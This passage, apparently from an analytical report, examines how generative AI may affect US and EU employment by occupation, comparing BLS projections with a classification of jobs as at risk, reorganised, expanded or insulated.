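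The projections are a weak guide to how fast AI will change employment. The technical note in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026) says the projections assume technology advances at its historical pace. BLS adjusts for AI cautiously because it has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in one industry compared with another. It also assumes full employment in 2035. If AI made every industry more productive at the same rate, the method would give higher output and the same number of jobs. The projected 3.5% growth in total employment therefore can't show whether AI will cause unemployment.

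Customer service shows how far forecasts can misjudge the pace of job losses. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Customer Service Representatives* put employment at 2,982,900 in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700 jobs by 2032. The latest projections start from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, almost 317,000 fewer than in 2022. That is nearly twice the loss BLS had expected over ten years, although changes in data and methods between editions may account for some of it. The Daily Herald, citing a separate survey, reports that the occupation lost 130,180 jobs in the year to May 2025, close to the 141,800 that BLS now expects it to lose in the decade to 2035.

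Changes in expected growth between editions may be better evidence of AI's effects than the levels are. Expected growth fell in only four of the 22 groups. The cuts were tiny in construction and office work, but larger in computer and mathematical jobs (2.8 percentage points) and in arts, design and media (1.3 points), two of the fields where people use generative AI most. BLS says that generative AI may limit demand for some media and design jobs, but it doesn't attribute either cut to AI, and the change of starting year also affects the figures.

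### Office administration, finance and law

Most office administration is work that an organisation does for itself, so demand for it depends on how much business the organisation does. A company that halves the cost of processing invoices doesn't have more invoices to process as a result. This makes the at-risk label plausible for data entry keyers, typists and payroll clerks, whose tasks are also easy to separate from other people's.

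The at-risk label is less convincing for the largest office occupations. General office clerks and ordinary secretaries together hold about 4.5 million jobs, and many of these workers do whatever comes up, from chasing a missing form to greeting a visitor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 6% fewer of each by 2035. That decline is much slower than the one for typists, but it amounts to 270,300 jobs, nearly four times the combined loss among data entry keyers, typists and payroll clerks. If these mixed jobs are strong bundles, they belong in the reorganised category, and the at-risk share of employment is smaller than OpenAI's figures imply.

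In finance, the classification separates workers who process transactions from those who are accountable for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects 5.6% fewer bookkeeping clerks and 5.0% more accountants and auditors. Cheaper audits create little extra demand, because a company that must have one audit a year won't order two. But regulation can increase demand. BLS expects 9.3% more financial examiners, and in the previous edition of its projections it attributed the growth to increased spending on compliance.

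Some at-risk jobs in finance pay well. Claims adjusters earned a median of $78,000 in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*. BLS expects the number of adjusters to fall by 5.5%, and has predicted that software and AI will automate much of their work. The at-risk label is doubtful for adjusters who inspect flooded houses or negotiate with angry claimants. An insurer could use AI to settle small claims and keep adjusters for these cases, which would place part of the occupation in the reorganised category.

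Personal financial advisers are another borderline case. An ageing population needs more advice about savings, but "robo-advisers", programs that choose investments automatically, take some of the business. BLS expects a net gain in jobs of 1.4%. Whether advisers are at risk or reorganised depends on how many clients want to trust a person with their retirement savings. That trust may or may not qualify as a relationship under OpenAI's strict definition of human necessity.

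In law, the projections improve with legal responsibility, from −5.2% for legal secretaries to −0.3% for paralegals and +4.7% for lawyers. This fits the earlier argument about bundling, because a lawyer who can search documents with AI has less reason to pass that work to a paralegal. Paralegals also have no licence of their own to protect them.

Court capacity also limits demand for legal work. If lower fees encourage more people to sue but the number of judges stays the same, the extra cases have to wait. This limit doesn't apply to contracts, tax advice or out-of-court settlements. Many tenants and small businesses now go without a lawyer because of the cost, so a large fall in fees could move lawyers into the expanded category, though clients might equally use the AI themselves instead of hiring a lawyer.

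### Software, media and design

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 10.2% more software developers by 2035 but 7.3% fewer computer programmers. It defines developers as people who design applications and programmers as people who write, modify and test code. The projections seem to support classifying developers as expanded and programmers as at risk.

Some of the contrast may come from job titles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributed the programmers' decline partly to automation and partly to other computer occupations taking over programming tasks. It also expected developers and similar staff to take over duties from systems administrators, whose numbers it now expects to fall by 4.1%. A programmer who learns to design software and gets a new title moves from a shrinking occupation to a growing one, perhaps while staying with the same employer. The two changes also differ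 greatly in size, with 8,100 fewer programmers and 174,700 more developers.

Other growth in computing has little to do with price. BLS expects 21% more information security analysts, mainly because companies face more cyberattacks, though AI tools offset a little of the demand. In user support, chatbots can solve many of the problems employees used to take to a help desk, and computers don't break more often when help gets cheaper. BLS expects 3.5% fewer support specialists.

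For developers, the main doubt is still whether buyers are responding to lower prices. The earlier evidence on software jobs didn't settle this, and the large cut to expected growth in computer occupations adds to the doubt.

The classification and the projections conflict directly on graphic designers. Richmond puts their demand elasticity among the highest of any US occupation, which points to expansion, but BLS expects 1.7% fewer designers by 2035. Both could be right if customers do the extra work themselves. A café owner who used to pay a designer for one poster a year might now make 20 with AI. Demand for posters would then be very elastic, but the designer would have lost an order.

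The audience limits demand for anything people read or watch. A publisher can produce ten times as many articles, but readers don't have ten times as many hours, and advertisers won't pay ten times as much to reach them. People who choose and direct the work seem to have better job prospects than those who make it. BLS expects 4.2% more art directors and 4.0% more producers and directors, but slightly fewer writers and special effects artists.

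The projections for publishing are hard to reconcile with recent history. BLS expects the number of proofreaders to fall by only 0.9% by 2035, but it fell by a third between 2019 and 2024, according to the Chicago Fed. For the projection to be right, the decline would have to stop almost immediately. The projected decline for journalists is larger, at 5.9%, although their responsibility for accuracy suggests that they belong in the reorganised category.

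### Retail, sales and hospitality

Cashiers have the largest projected loss of any US occupation, 200,600 jobs, but they probably belong in the largely insulated category because much of their work, such as scanning groceries, is physical and not done by language models. Self-checkout machines and online shopping have been replacing cashiers for years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 250,700 more stockers and order fillers over the same projection period, probably because online orders need people to collect the goods. The classification does little to explain the main cause of change in either occupation.

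Sales jobs divide according to what the customer needs from the seller. Telemarketers follow a script, work by phone and need no licence, and BLS expects their number to fall by 21.4%. Sales representatives for technical products have to understand a customer's equipment and win the customer's trust, and BLS expects their number to grow by 1.2%. It expects the number of other wholesale representatives to fall by 0.9%.

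Cheaper selling doesn't give customers more money. If AI lets every printer supplier make twice as many sales calls, they may win customers from each other, but total printer sales will hardly change. The at-risk label is most doubtful where buyers are already tired of automated messages. Calls from a person may become more effective as automated messages fill inboxes, though this would help good salespeople more than people reading a script.

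In hospitality, AI affects only a small part of what customers pay for. If office work makes up 5% of the price of a restaurant meal and AI halves the cost of that work, the meal gets 2.5% cheaper at most. Demand for cooks and waiters depends far more on people's incomes. BLS expects 12.1% more restaurant cooks and 2.0% more waiters, but 5.2% fewer short-order cooks and 3.0% fewer food preparation workers. Kitchen jobs can therefore decline even if they are insulated from AI, and ordering screens or cooking machines could threaten more of them.

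Travel agents are again the weakest example of expansion. BLS projects that their employment in the US will grow by only 0.2%, or about 100 jobs. Event planners are a better candidate, with expected growth of 5.8%. Much of their work happens at the venue, so a customer who has a chatbot still needs somebody there to handle problems such as a caterer not turning up.

### Health, education and public administration

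In these three sectors, the person who uses a service often doesn't pay its full price. A government, an insurer or a school board decides how much to buy, so a fall in costs may not change the quantity.

Suppose an insurer covers 12 sessions of physiotherapy per patient. A physiotherapist used to treat eight patients a day and can treat ten once AI writes the notes. The insurer still covers only 12 sessions, even though each costs less to provide, so the clinic needs 20% fewer physiotherapist days for the same patients. If the insurer used its savings to cover 15 sessions, the clinic would need as many physiotherapists as before.

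Limits of this kind are decisions that governments and insurers can change. Richmond recommends reforming procurement and reimbursement so that more people can get the services AI makes cheaper. The elasticity in OpenAI's rule depends on these policies staying roughly as they are.

Home health aides and nursing assistants belong in the insulated category because they provide physical care. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of aides to grow by 18.1%, more than almost any exposed occupation, but they don't count as "expanded" because the growth comes from an ageing population rather than falling prices. Their wages may depend more on public budgets than on AI.

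Medical records specialists illustrate the opposite problem. They work mainly with digital information, so the rule would probably put many of them at risk, but BLS expects their employment to grow 7.8%. More patients mean more records, so employment may grow even as each record takes less labour. BLS expects employment to fall 4.4% among medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into text in the same growing sector. Speech recognition can do nearly all of their work, so additional patients create less demand for them.

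The number of users can entirely determine employment in a sector such as schools. BLS expects employment to change by −0.4% for elementary and middle school teachers, −0.2% for secondary teachers and −0.3% for teaching assistants. These jobs differ a good deal in their exposure to AI, so the nearly identical figures presumably reflect the number of pupils. In universities, BLS expects growth of 17.9% for teachers of health subjects and no change for teachers of English literature. Both groups can prepare classes with AI, but demand for health workers creates demand for people to train them.

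Adults' need for retraining depends less on birth rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 10.8% more training and development specialists, and has named rapid technological change, including AI, as a reason. AI creates this demand by making old skills obsolete, so the demand can grow even if training gets no cheaper. However, AI can also deliver the training, which weakens the case for this classification.

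In public administration, legal authority keeps many exposed jobs in the reorganised category. Richmond gives the example of customs work, where an accountable person must exercise public power. Crisis social workers are in the same category, but mainly because of their relationship with clients. Caseloads limit demand for both jobs. Quicker paperwork doesn't bring more lorries to the border, though it may let an office clear a backlog.

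This authority comes from laws, which lawmakers can change. If a parliament allowed software to approve routine benefit claims and required a person only for refusals, part of benefits staff's work would immediately be at risk. Political decisions can also affect employment more than AI does. BLS projects a 3.4% fall in federal employment and a 0.9% rise in state and local government. It also projects a 7.4% fall in the number of correctional officers, whose work is among the most insulated from language models.

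### Construction, repair and transport

Construction companies employ exposed workers in the office and insulated workers on the site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cost estimators to fall by 3.1%, and had already named estimating software as the reason in its previous edition. It expects the number of electricians to grow by 9.2% and the number of plumbers by 6.8%.

Drafters, who turn designs into technical drawings, show that exposed occupations can have different outlooks. BLS expects 6.0% fewer mechanical drafters but 5.2% more architectural and civil drafters. Both groups use similar software, so the difference probably comes from demand, which depends on manufacturing for mechanical drafters and on building for architectural and civil drafters. Cheaper drawings won't lead to many new building projects if interest rates rise or a city stops issuing permits.

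AI's electricity use can also increase demand for insulated workers. BLS expects utilities to be the fastest-growing sector, partly because of data centres, but the 9.8% increase amounts to only 58,800 jobs. Solar installers and wind turbine technicians together would gain fewer than 15,000. These workers would benefit from AI without using it, and OpenAI's rule has no category for them.

Transport jobs divide in much the same way. BLS expects 7.6% fewer shipping and inventory clerks, since cheaper record-keeping doesn't create more parcels. It expects 17.6% more logisticians, who plan how goods move, as online shopping makes deliveries more complicated. Logisticians' jobs could be reorganised or expanded, depending on whether better planning brings in enough new business to offset the time AI saves.

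BLS expects employment to grow 3.8% for heavy truck drivers and 11.5% for taxi drivers. These projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, which is especially doubtful for drivers because driverless taxis and trucks are already on the road.

### Differences between EU countries

Sectors employ different mixes of occupations, so the same rule gives different results in countries with different economies. The table shows Richmond's shares of employment for the EU and six of its members.

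| | At risk | Reorganised | Expanded | Insulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 14% | 27% | 12% | 47% |
| Germany | 17% | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Greece | 17% | 23% | 13% | 47% |
| Latvia | 9% | 30% | 13% | 48% |
| Luxembourg | 13% | 41% | 22% | 25% |
| Romania | 10% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| Sweden | 10% | 33% | 16% | 41% |

The share of jobs at risk ranges from about 9% in Latvia and Lithuania to 17% in Germany and Greece. Luxembourg has the largest share of reorganised jobs and Romania the smallest, presumably because Luxembourg has many banks, professional firms and European institutions, while more of Romania's workers are in farming and manufacturing.

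High exposure in a country doesn't mean that a high share of its exposed jobs are at risk. Luxembourg ranks first by exposure, with about three-quarters of its jobs in exposed occupations, but only about one in six of those jobs is at risk. In Romania, roughly four in ten jobs are exposed, and a quarter of those are at risk. In Germany, 30% of exposed jobs are at risk.

Richmond divided the workers in each broad occupational group among detailed occupations in the same way for every country, so these figures don't measure national institutions. Suppose this method counts 60% of jobs in a broad group of clerks as at risk in every country. The group then adds 3 percentage points to the at-risk share of a country where 5% of workers are clerks, and 6 points where 10% are.

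If the second country passed a law requiring a person to answer every customer's call, its at-risk share would still include the same 6 points, because the labels and the division within each group are the same across the EU. Strong unions, strict rules on dismissal or a generous health budget would not change the figures. A profession that needs a licence in one country but not in its neighbour has the same label in both.

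The shares also don't show how employers in each country are using AI. Richmond cites an analysis of a 2025 European Central Bank survey that found firms using AI were not, on average, cutting employment relative to other firms. Firms that used it intensively were more likely to be hiring, although this may be because growing firms invest in AI sooner. To compare countries properly, researchers would have to follow the same occupation under different national rules, which Richmond lists among the questions that still need research.
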